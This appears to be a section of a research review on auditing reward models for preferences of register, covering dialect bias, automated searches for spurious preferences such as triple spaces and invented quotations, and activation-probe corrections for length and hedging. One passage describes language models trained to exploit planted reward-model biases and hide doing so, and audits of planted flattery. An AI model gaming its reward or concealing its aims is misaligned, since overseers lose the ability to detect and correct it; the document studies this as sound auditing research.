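A prefix on the response describes whoever is answering, so these results can't show how a reward model treats different users, though they do show that four words can outweigh the quality of an answer. To test how the model treats different users, a tester could put the same sentence in the prompt instead and pair each version of the prompt with replies in two registers.

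### Replies in African American English

Users who never mention their race may still write in a dialect associated with it, and a reply may or may not match that dialect. African American English, which many Black Americans speak, has its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open-weight reward models on this dialect.

The experiment started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response, nearly all in mainstream American English. Software translated the prompts and responses into the dialect using ten rules of grammar and ten rules for spelling words as they sound. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In earlier research, speakers of the dialect judged the grammar rules acceptable in at least 91% of cases. They rated the spelling rules 4.7 out of 5 for preserving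 the meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural.

Mire and colleagues first checked how often the reward models scored the better response higher. When the prompt and both responses were in dialect, accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12. Some errors were serious. When the question about the PIN was in mainstream English, one reward model favoured a refusal, but in dialect it favoured a reply that gave the number.

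A drop in accuracy shows that a reward model is worse at telling good answers from bad ones in the dialect, but not that it scores the dialect lower. The direct test compared the scores of the same text in the two varieties. On the translated texts, all 17 reward models scored mainstream English higher, with large effects of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference.

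The translated texts may therefore have exaggerated the penalty, since a reward model could be reacting to odd spelling. The human-written pairs are also a poor test. Most are tweets, and they had no prompts, so the reward models scored them as answers to an empty message. A better experiment would have speakers of the dialect write replies to real requests.

The third test is the closest to the crossed design. Mire and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and compared a mainstream reply with its translation, first for prompts in mainstream English and then for prompts in dialect. Every reward model favoured the mainstream reply in both cases. Averaged over the 17, its lead was 0.62 standard deviations when the user wrote in mainstream English and 0.57 when the user wrote in African American English. The user's dialect made almost no difference. (The two figures use different standard deviations,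 so subtracting them is only approximate.)

Reward models may inherit a preference for standard English from the language models they start from. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a standard continuation was more predictable to all six language models than one in dialect, even when the preceding text was in dialect. When the models had to choose between continuations, most picked the standard one, but Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63% of the time after text in dialect.

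### Why a second dialect study disagrees

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found less uniform results with ten newer open-weight reward models. Elle tested them on 1,200 reasoning problems, each in standard English and in African American English. For each problem, Elle kept the correct answer the same and subtracted its reward under the dialect prompt from its reward under the standard prompt.

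Eight of the ten reward models had a statistically significant gap. Five gave the answer more reward when the question was in standard English, and three gave it more when the question was in dialect. The direction also changed with the type of problem:

| Type of problem | Average gap (positive means more reward for the standard prompt) |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04, not significant |
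| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These results can hold alongside those of Mire and colleagues, because the two studies change different things. Here is an invented reward model that fits both:

| | Reply in standard English | Reply in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in standard English | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Prompt in dialect | 5.2 | 4.7 |

Mire and colleagues compare replies within a row, and would find that writing the reply in dialect lowers the reward by 0.6 or 0.5. Elle compares prompts within the first column, and would find that asking the question in dialect raises the answer's reward by 0.2. Because the second comparison is across prompts, the 0.2 gap might come entirely from the prompt constant. The same is true of the gaps Elle actually measured and of their changes of sign between tasks. Those gaps show that the reward models react to the dialect of the question, but not that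 training on these rewards would give speakers of the dialect worse answers. A tester could settle that by adding a wrong answer to each problem and checking whether the right answer's lead over it shrinks when the question is in dialect.

Elle also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a fixed question, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". For African American English, the difference was 0.50, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

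The prompt constant cancels here, but the words don't form matched pairs. "Lil" and "calculate" differ in meaning as well as dialect, and neither is a sensible answer. Still, the result suggests that reward models don't penalise the dialect's vocabulary in every context. The human-written pairs in *Rejected Dialects* also suggest this, and most of them come from the same collection of tweets that supplied some of Elle's words. A plausible explanation is that reward models penalise dialect mainly where it is unusual in their training data, namely in a chatbot's full-length answer to a question. The difference could also come from the choice of reward models, since no reward model appears in both studies.

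Neither study fully separates the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar spelling, but another of Elle's experiments helps distinguish them. The share of problems that language models (not reward models) solved fell by 3.1 percentage points when the questions were in African American English. Random typing errors, odd capitals and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points, so unfamiliar text in general doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. The same controls would be easy to add to a test of reward models.

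If an LLM judge provides the reward, the format of the test can change the result. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), language models rated the writers of tweets for traits such as sophistication. When they rated tweets one at a time, African American English got the lowest rating for sophistication 2,576 more times than standard English did. The difference rose to 4,211 when they saw both versions of a tweet together. A tester should therefore use the same format as training.

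### Should a reply suit its reader?

Demir and colleagues propose a penalty that aims for invariance, meaning that two users with the same request get equivalent replies. One objection is that good writers adapt to their readers. A doctor who asks about a drug may want technical terms that would confuse a patient, and a reward model that scored jargon the same for both would be worse. By this argument, a large difference between the gaps in a crossed design could be a sign of a good reward model.

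Demir and colleagues partly agree, so they apply the penalty only to invariant pairs. But they acknowledge that their labels depend on contestable judgements about when race or gender should matter. The objection is stronger for some cues than for others. A doctor's question is good evidence of what the doctor can understand, but being a woman is very weak evidence of wanting a warmer budget plan, and a reward model that favours warmer plans for women is applying a stereotype.

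Someone who writes in African American English might want a reply in the same dialect, and a reward model that always favours mainstream English would then score that reply too low. Speakers of the dialect, or Black Americans more broadly, gave their views in three studies, and their answers mostly don't support automatically matching the user's dialect.

In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025), 498 speakers of African American English answered hard questions about short videos with suggestions from two chatbots, one using their dialect and one using standard English. They relied more on the standard English chatbot, trusted it more and preferred it overall. Another 487 people, who used queer slang, had no significant preference between a standard English chatbot and one that used their slang, though they felt a stronger social presence with the one that used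 slang.

Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, found the same pattern when 12 university students who spoke African American English read chatbot conversations. The students rated the standard version best on every quality, including trustworthiness and warmth, and the heaviest dialect worst. In speech, however, listeners rated a chatbot with an African American voice and light dialect as warmer and more similar to themselves than a standard chatbot. The written dialect may have scored lower partly because it was badly imitated, since the heaviest version relied on spellings that mimic pronunciation.

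Bad imitation can't fully explain why people might not want a chatbot to use their dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) showed Black Americans text that language models wrote after seeing authentic examples. The readers found the dialect about as authentic as real speech and didn't consider it mocking or offensive. But when the researchers asked 104 people where they would want a chatbot to use it, most chose mainstream English or an option to switch between the two. Having the chatbot automatically match the user's dialect was more acceptable for text messages, while mainstream English was the most popular choice for email.

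By this standard, favouring a mainstream reply to a question in African American English isn't necessarily a fault. Mire and colleagues recognise the difficulty and argue that speakers of the dialect should decide. The lower accuracy they found is a fault either way, since users who don't want a chatbot to imitate their dialect still want it to understand them. A tester could measure this understanding by translating only the prompt and leaving both replies in mainstream English, as a real chatbot would probably write them.

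The tester therefore has to decide what the right result is for each kind of prompt before scoring anything. For example:

| What changes in the prompt | What changes in the reply | Result to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| The user's gender, in a question about budgets | Warm or plain | The same gap for both |
| The user's dialect, in a question about a fever | Correct or incorrect advice | The same gap for both |
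| A doctor or a patient asks about a drug | Technical or everyday terms | A larger gap in favour of technical terms for the doctor |
| A user asks for help with a text message, with or without a request to keep it in African American English | Dialect or mainstream English | Dialect wins when the user asks for it |

The last row matters most for people who want the choice that Sandoval's participants asked for. A reward model that favours mainstream English even after an explicit request for another dialect would train a chatbot to ignore such requests. The tests in *Rejected Dialects* can't detect this, because they change the dialect of the prompt without adding a request for a reply in that dialect.

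## Automated search for preferences nobody has listed

The tests so far require someone to suspect a specific preference, such as favouring lists or penalising a dialect, before building any pairs. Skywork-V2-8B often gives higher scores to text with three spaces between the words, a preference few people would think to check for. This open-weight reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 when Wang and colleagues tested it in early 2026. They found the preference by using an automated loop to test attributes suggested by a language model.

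### The search loop

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, such as workplace emails and medical advice, and used language models to turn each topic into a set of user prompts. The search treats each topic separately:

1. Six open-weight language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model, the proposer, reads several answers to the same prompt along with their scores and suggests attributes that go with the scores.
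3. A rewriter, GPT-5 mini, adds each suggested attribute to existing answers and changes as little else as possible.
4. The loop measures how much the attribute raises the reward and how often an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the answer that has it. Attributes with a high reward and a low rate of approval from the judge survive.
5. A language model writes variations of the survivors, and steps 3 and 4 begin again.

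Wang and colleagues invert the scores they show the proposer, so that the answer with the highest reward appears to have the lowest score. They then ask the proposer what the low-scoring answers have in common, which steers it towards faults rather than virtues. They don't tell it that the scores come from a reward model, because it might then repeat known biases from its training data.

The two aims in step 4 can conflict. Suppose one attribute raises the reward by 2.0 and the judge picks it 40% of the time, while another raises the reward by 1.0 and the judge picks it 10% of the time. The search keeps both, because the first has the larger gain and the second has the lower approval rate. An attribute with a gain of 0.8 and an approval rate of 45% is worse than both on each measure, so the search drops it first. The search also misses any preference that the judge shares, such as one for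 flattery.

The main runs began with 64 attributes per topic, carried 16 from each round to the next and ended with 10. To test whether the variations helped, Wang and colleagues compared five rounds, three rounds and a single round, testing 320 attributes each time. Five rounds gave the best results and one round the worst. This is weak evidence, because they ran each version only once and only six topics produced anything to compare.

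### From a typo to triple spaces

The triple-space preference shows what the variations can do. On prompts asking for the assistant's opinion about politics, one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo. The proposer picked up on it, and the search went on from there:

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | How often the judge picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
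| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised typos and doubled words, so a tester who checked only for typos would have found no fault. In early rounds, the search keeps some attributes that lower the reward, and two variations later it reached triple spaces, which raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 on unseen prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 means a 77% chance that the triple-spaced answer is preferred. Ordinary chatbots don't write this way, so a policy might never encounter the preference in training.

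### Separating real preferences from lucky ones

A search that tries hundreds of attributes on small batches of prompts will, by chance, turn up some that only appear to affect the reward. If a tester checks 100 attributes that have no effect, each at the 5% significance level, about five will pass. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of attributes tested.

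Wang and colleagues applied this correction to each topic's final candidates on held-out prompts. They also used three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast), because a side effect of one rewriter may not appear in the others. After removing duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't mind, they had 17 candidates left from 7 of the 20 topics.

They then tested the 17 on a further set of unseen prompts. To count as confirmed, an attribute had to raise the reward with at least two of the three rewriters. The test takes the middle one of the three p-values, doubles it, and multiplies it by 17, and the result has to be below 0.01. The judge's dislike had to pass the same test. Ten of the 17 passed both. Some examples from the 17:

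| Attribute | Type of prompt | Change in reward with GPT-5 mini, Claude and Grok as rewriters | How often the judge picked it | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2% | Yes |
| Bracketed explanations of technical terms | The model's consciousness | +2.16, +1.47, +1.54 | 26–39% | Yes |
| An opening that promises objective analysis "as an AI" | Political opinions | +1.16, +1.33, +1.32 | 36–41% | Yes |
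| A quotation from a named official, with no source | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 8–18% | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50% | No |
| Long bullet points instead of short, punchy ones | TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 18–33% | No |

"Hope this helps!" failed only because the judge showed no preference either way. The reward model clearly favours the phrase, and a gap of 0.9 gives the answer that includes it a 71% chance of winning. This still matters for an audit of register, because a developer who doesn't want stock phrases at the end of every reply would treat it as a fault regardless of the judge's verdict.

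The TikTok result shows why a tester needs several rewriters. If GPT-5 mini were the only one, long bullet points would look like the strongest preference, but the effect nearly vanishes when Claude does the rewriting. GPT-5 mini was also the only rewriter used in the search, so the search tended to select attributes that look strong when GPT-5 mini adds them. In the final test, GPT-5 mini gave the highest of the three estimates for 12 of the 17 attributes, where about six would be expected by chance, so the estimates from Claude and Grok are a better guide to how strong each preference is.

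Two of the ten confirmed attributes have weaker support than the rest. One is encouraging people who believe a conspiracy theory to document what they observe, and the other is mentioning mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. For both, the reward model's preference appeared in GPT-5 mini's and Claude's versions, but the judge's dislike appeared in GPT-5 mini's and Grok's, so only GPT-5 mini's versions met both conditions.

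To save money, Wang and colleagues compared each rewritten answer with the untouched original instead of comparing two rewrites, as RATE does. Using three rewriters doesn't remove a side effect that all three share. The originals are also a problem, because many came from small language models and contain very little information. One confirmed attribute is a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. In two of the three pairs they print for it, the original is little more than "I can't help with that." Almost any relevant sentence might raise the reward of such an answer. A control version with a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from the attribute. Triple spaces don't have this problem, since they add no words.

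The unsourced quotation concerns content rather than register. In one pair, the original answer says it can't provide information about a newspaper's publication history, and the rewrite adds a denial from an invented editor-in-chief, Jane Doe. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they tested invented details of any kind that weren't obviously wrong. These raised the reward by 2.5 on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of beating the original, while the judge picked them 16% of the time. A preference found by search may therefore be a special case of a broader one, and a tester should try broader and narrower versions before reporting it.

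### Preferences that appear only on some topics

Searching one topic at a time can catch preferences like the one for lists, which added 0.02 to Skywork-V2-8B's reward on the broad mixture of prompts and 2.30 on how-to guides. Bold type raised the reward by 0.39 on the broad mixture and 1.04 on how-to guides, while emojis and exclamation marks lowered it on both.

Triple spaces varied even more. Wang and colleagues measured their effect on all 20 topics, including these:

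| Type of prompt | Change in reward from triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 (not clearly above zero) |
| School mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Short explanation of a scientific concept | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The effect was negative on seven topics. Its average across all 20 was +0.07, so a test that mixed the topics equally would have found almost no effect. The reward model seems to give text with odd spacing lower scores where neatness matters, in code and emails, and higher scores in conversation, though nobody has explained why.

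A developer using this kind of search should therefore take the topics from what users actually ask. Wang and colleagues wrote their topics by hand and generated the prompts, because they had trouble extracting clean topics from public chat logs.

### What the search misses

Wang and colleagues tested whether the proposer would detect preferences they had planted. They chose three attributes that a simple program can identify: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. Whenever an answer had the attribute, they added a fixed amount to its reward and subtracted the same amount from the score that stood in for the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores to imitate everything else that affects them.

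The proposer often named the planted attribute even when the noise was far larger than the planted effect. This suggests that it names whatever differs visibly between answers, such as headings and lists, whether or not the difference correlates with the score. The result supports Wang and colleagues' view that the search is unlikely to miss something obvious and widespread, but it doesn't show how well the search finds obscure preferences. The test also covered only the proposing step, with ten trials for each setting.

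The proposer's success depended heavily on how common the attribute was. It did best when a good share of the answers had the attribute and a good share didn't. If an attribute occurs in 1% of answers and the proposer reads eight answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one of them has it is about 8%. If every answer has the attribute, the proposer has no answers without it to compare them with.

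This gap is serious for register because the language models that supply the answers all write in roughly the same way. They won't answer in African American English unless asked, so the proposer would have no reason to suggest dialect, and the search would probably miss the strong preference for mainstream English that Mire and colleagues found. Variation can overcome this limit, as it did with triple spaces, which occurred in none of the original answers that Wang and colleagues checked. But that discovery depended on one typo in one answer. A tester can rely less on luck by instructing the language models in step 1 to answer in many registers, or by adding a list of registers to the proposer's suggestions.

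A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Thirteen of the 20 topics produced no candidates, which could mean that the reward model has no faults there or that the proposer didn't think of them. *UNMASK* (2026) reports the same difficulty with an automated search of RewardBench 2's preference data. The search rediscovered known patterns without prompting, such as an association between length and the preferred answer. In the subset on following precise instructions, it tested 95 candidates and none was significant. That subset may contain no patterns, or only patterns that the search couldn't express.

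### Using correct answers as the standard

A search can avoid relying on a judge's taste if some answers are objectively right. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built such a search for LLM judges. It starts with seven known biases. A larger language model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of these biases, and the judge chooses between the two answers. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice and then explain that explanation. The larger model reads these explanations and names the biases it sees in them.

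A new bias counts as valid if adding it to wrong answers raises the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, a set of questions with verifiable answers. The search found 14 to 48 valid biases in each of seven fairly small open-weight judges, and adding them raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. In one model family, the larger models had fewer valid biases.

These counts are probably too high, since the rule accepts any rise in the error rate, however small. The rule is also too strict for register, because it never counts a preference between a formal and a casual answer when both are correct. The method also needs a judge that can explain its choices, and a conventional reward model produces only a number.

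### RewardExplainer

He and colleagues approached that last problem by training a separate language model, RewardExplainer, to explain a reward model's choices. It reads a prompt, a higher-reward answer and a lower-reward answer, then writes a few short statements of what the reward model may have favoured. In one example, the reward model FsfairX scored two answers about mixing red and blue paint. One was a tidy list, and the other ended "Kind of interesting how that works, right?" The list scored 1.1 higher. One explanation was that FsfairX favours direct wording over conversational filler. Making the chatty answer more direct raised its reward by 0.5, and making the list chattier lowered its reward by 1.2.

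The explainer first learns to imitate about 4,800 sets of explanations written by GPT-4o. It then writes several explanations for each of 4,000 new pairs, and a rewriter tests each explanation by adding and removing the attribute. Direct preference optimization trains the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests over ones that didn't. After training, the explainer can explain a new pair without rewriting.

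He and colleagues trained explainers for three open-weight reward models. The table gives the share of explanations that passed both tests on pairs the explainer hadn't seen, using Qwen3-4B as the underlying language model:

| Reward model | GPT-4o | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38% | 38% | 43% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35% | 27% | 41% |

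The improvement in the last column comes from the reward model's scores, since the first stage alone does no better than GPT-4o. More than half of RewardExplainer's finished explanations still fail, so a tester shouldn't report one as a preference without testing it first.

He and colleagues looked for general habits by collecting the explanations for 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and having language models merge them into 15 statements. Many concern register, including preferences for friendly and validating language, visible structure, a closing summary and a stated level of confidence. Some seem to conflict. One is that the reward model favours plain answers without unnecessary commentary, and another is that it sometimes favours added length with little new information. These could both be true on different prompts, but the list doesn't include which prompts or the size of any effect.

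#### Turning explanations into training data

He and colleagues also looked for preferences that a developer would want to remove. They took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept an explanation only if the reward model had disagreed with the human choice and the explanation had passed both rewriting tests. For RM-Mistral-7B this produced six suspected faults:

- padding that repeats the answer;
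- polished, expert-sounding style;
- repeating the user's details back to them;
- adding neighbouring topics;
- more forceful wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

Human choices are a better standard than an LLM judge in some respects, but this filter can also flag reasonable preferences. If people preferred one answer because it was correct and the reward model scored the other higher because it was well organised, the filter lists good organisation as a suspected bias.

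For each suspected fault, He and colleagues had GPT-4o add the attribute to the rejected answer in 500 pairs of human preference data, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. GPT-4o then checked the pairs, and the researchers kept only those in which the chosen answer was still better and lacked the attribute. That left 528 to 811 pairs for each reward model. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained the reward model further. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

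They measured the results with RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to several kinds of misleading answer, and with JudgeBiasBench, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduced to measure 12 biases. (On that benchmark Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that Wang and colleagues searched, is also highly susceptible to several biases.) JudgeBench served as a check on general ability. Higher is better throughout:

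| Reward model and training | RewardHackBench | Its style category | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 70.2 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| with ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 79.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| with targeted pairs | 77.8 | 78.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, original | 70.2 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| with ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 75.7 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| with targeted pairs | 78.7 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
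| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, original | 76.9 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| with ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| with targeted pairs | 78.0 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The targeted pairs helped the two older reward models on both bias benchmarks, but ordinary pairs also produced 60% to 70% of the gain on RewardHackBench. The Skywork model, which started out better, barely changed. General ability dipped slightly for RM-Mistral-7B and Skywork. In the style category, which is the closest to register, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary ones for any of the three models.

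Benchmarks are also an indirect check. He and colleagues could have repeated the rewriting tests after training to see whether the reward for polished style or forceful wording had shrunk. That would also have revealed any overcorrection, which is a risk because the attribute appears only in the worse answer of every targeted pair. A reward model could therefore learn to penalise the attribute itself. This would do little harm if the attribute were padding, but with statements of uncertainty it could lead the model to score honest hedging lower.

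### Choosing between the two methods

The search and the explainer answer different needs:

| | Wang and colleagues' search | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A topic | Two answers with different rewards |
| Result | A few attributes per topic, with the average effect of each | Possible reasons for one choice, with no effect size |
| Standard for a fault | An LLM judge, then a manual check | Human choices in existing data |
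| Attributes absent from the answers | Can reach some through variations | Can't name them |
| Work for a new reward model | Repeat the search | Retrain the explainer, then explain any number of pairs cheaply |

The search is more useful than RewardExplainer for an audit before release, because the developer needs to know how large a preference is and on which topics it occurs. RewardExplainer suits a developer who already has many pairs on which the reward model and people disagree and wants to know what to test. Neither method rewrites twice, so the developer still needs to run a separate RATE experiment on any preference that could delay a release.

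### A blind test with planted preferences

When an automated search or a human auditor reports ten preferences, nobody knows how many it missed. Researchers can count the misses if they plant the preferences in advance. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit 52 invented reward model biases and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams of people to investigate it.

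In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training and repeat it with an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. They first train the model on invented documents that describe the 52 biases. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to, for example, recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with a decimal place, and answers that reassure the user that mathematics can be difficult. They then train the model further by rewarding it for acting on most of the biases, and finally train it not to admit to them. The model also acted on five biases that they had left out of the further training, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

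*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not all of the four teams succeeded, even after tens of hours of researchers' time. The original audits included prompting tricks and an inspection of the model's internals. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. The share rose to 11.4% when they had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. Both tricks failed almost completely on the replica.

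Kocher and colleagues had more success with the replica when they compared it with the language model it came from. They ran both on ordinary web text and listed the words that the replica had become more likely to produce. "Chocolate" and "decimal" were near the top, and the full list contained clues to at least a third of the 52 biases. On Spanish or multilingual text, the replica had become more likely to produce colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

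All of these results come from audits of a policy. The 52 biases were false beliefs the policy held about reward models, and no team examined a reward model that had those biases. A reward model also can't conceal anything in conversation, and a tester can score as many pairs as time allows. The success rates therefore don't carry over to the methods in this section.

Later work on policies suggests that register is among the easier things to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in 56 language models and had an AI agent investigate them, with ten guesses for each. Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs. The best additional tool had another language model write many varied text openings for the target to continue, and it raised this rate to 58%. The agent reliably found flattery and emotional bonding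 through chat alone, because they show up in ordinary replies. Behaviours that depend on a particular situation were harder to find.

A blind test of reward model audits could use the same design. One team would secretly choose several registers, reverse the recorded choices in some training pairs to favour those registers, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals, and train a reward model on the result. A second team would search the model for preferences without knowing what had been planted. The planted preferences should include one that appears only on a single topic and one for a register that chatbots rarely use, because the search is most likely to miss these.

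## Evidence from inside the reward model

The tests so far use only the text given to a reward model and the score it returns. A tester who has the model's weights can also read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce the score. The tester can then check whether hedging, for example, produces a recognisable pattern in the activations, erase that pattern, and score the same text again. A tester with only the scores has to rewrite the answer to remove a hedge, which may change the claim.

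The last step of the computation is usually simple. *BiasReducer* writes it as

r = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, a list of numbers (often thousands) that represents the prompt and response together. The list w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. To get w·h, the model multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results.

### Finding a direction and removing it

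Fein and colleagues start with two sets of texts that differ in one attribute, such as hedged and flat answers to the same questions. They record h for every text, average it within each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

p = (mean h of hedged texts − mean h of flat texts) / length of that difference

The result is a linear probe, a direction that points from flat text towards hedged text. The product p·h measures how far a particular text lies in that direction. To remove the direction, they replace h with

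h − α(p·h)p

With α at 1, nothing is left along p. An α of 0.5 removes half, and anything above 1 overshoots and reverses the sign.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers. Hedged texts average (4, 3) and flat texts (1, −1), so the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and p is (0.6, 0.8). Let w be (1, −2), b be 0 and α be 1:

| Answer | h | p·h | Reward | h after removal | Reward after removal |
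|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but hedged | (4, 2) | 4 | 0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 4 |
| Wrong and flat | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 | 1 | (0.4, −0.3) | 1 |

This reward model prefers the wrong answer, and without the hedging direction it prefers the right one.

In general, removal changes the reward by −α(p·h)(w·p). The factor w·p is how much one unit of hedging changes the reward, here 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. If w·p were zero, the model could distinguish hedged from flat text perfectly and still score them alike. A probe that detects a register therefore doesn't show a preference unless the tester also checks how the probe's direction affects the score.

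### Length

Fein and colleagues applied the method to five open-weight reward models. Three are from the Skywork-V2 family and share a training procedure, so they aren't fully independent evidence. The others are a recent model from the research institute AllenAI and an OpenAssistant model from 2023.

For length, they used school mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 180 words, a right answer of about 170, and a padded version of the right answer of nearly 480. A good reward model should pick the right answer over the wrong one equally often in both versions:

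| Reward model | Concise right answer wins | Padded right answer wins | Padded right answer wins after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

The OpenAssistant model can't distinguish correct mathematics from incorrect here, and it succeeds in 84% of the padded comparisons only because it rewards length. Removing the direction eliminates this false success but doesn't make the model any better at judging mathematics.

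The four newer models have the opposite fault. Their developers tried to train out the preference for long answers, and the models now often score a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. Removal closes most of the gap for three of them, but the change for the Llama-based Skywork model isn't statistically significant. Penalizing padding is reasonable, but not so heavily that a wrong answer outscores a right one. If the language model that padded the solutions also introduced mistakes, some of the drop would be justified.

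In all four newer models, length and reward correlate positively on the RewardBench 2 responses, at 0.27 to 0.47, so a tester who looked only at correlations would have reached the opposite conclusion.

### Hedging

The hedging test compares "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to answer the question should rank a flat right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a flat wrong answer last. The reward models mostly preferred wrong answers without the hedge. These are simple averages over the four sets, before and after removing the hedging direction:

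| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated flatly | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% → 46% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 26% → 70% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 5% → 60% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 13% → 64% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 5% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |

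The average loss of accuracy before removal was 22.6 percentage points. The one exception to the pattern for wrong answers was the AllenAI model on the PlausibleQA set, where it chose the hedged version 63% of the time.

The penalty also barely depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the flat version of the right answer in 99.7% of cases where it ranked the answers correctly and in 98.6% of cases where it didn't. After removal, the figures were 65% and 34%. The hidden state evidently contained information about how reliable the answer was, which the penalty for hedging had masked. The gap between 65% and 34% is better evidence than the drop in the penalty, because a crude correction could have lowered the penalty by making the model favor hedged answers everywhere.

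Fein and colleagues built the hedging probe from a single phrase, so it might have captured little beyond that phrase. To check, they took 257 cases on RewardBench 2 in which removing the probe's direction changed a reward model's choice, and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each response expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.3 and the others 2.4, so the direction also covers other ways of sounding unsure, though the difference is modest. The questions in the main test all have definite answers, so it would take a separate test to show whether these reward models penalise a hedge about a treatment whose benefits are uncertain.

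Another experiment shows that removal can go too far and that the right strength has to be found separately for each reward model. Fein and colleagues labelled each right answer "confidence: low", "medium" or "high", and measured whether the reward model favoured higher confidence on questions where it also picked the right answer. When they removed the confidence directions completely, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen 8B model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model. Removing half left the Llama-based model at 0.35. At a removal strength (α) of 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for all three Skywork models.

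### What removal costs

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The reported average stayed at 70.1% when the hedging direction was removed, although the figures for the individual reward models imply a drop of about 0.4 points. Fein and colleagues count a loss of less than 5 points as acceptable. That limit is lenient, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, but most of the measured losses are well below it. The largest were about 2 points, for the OpenAssistant and AllenAI models.

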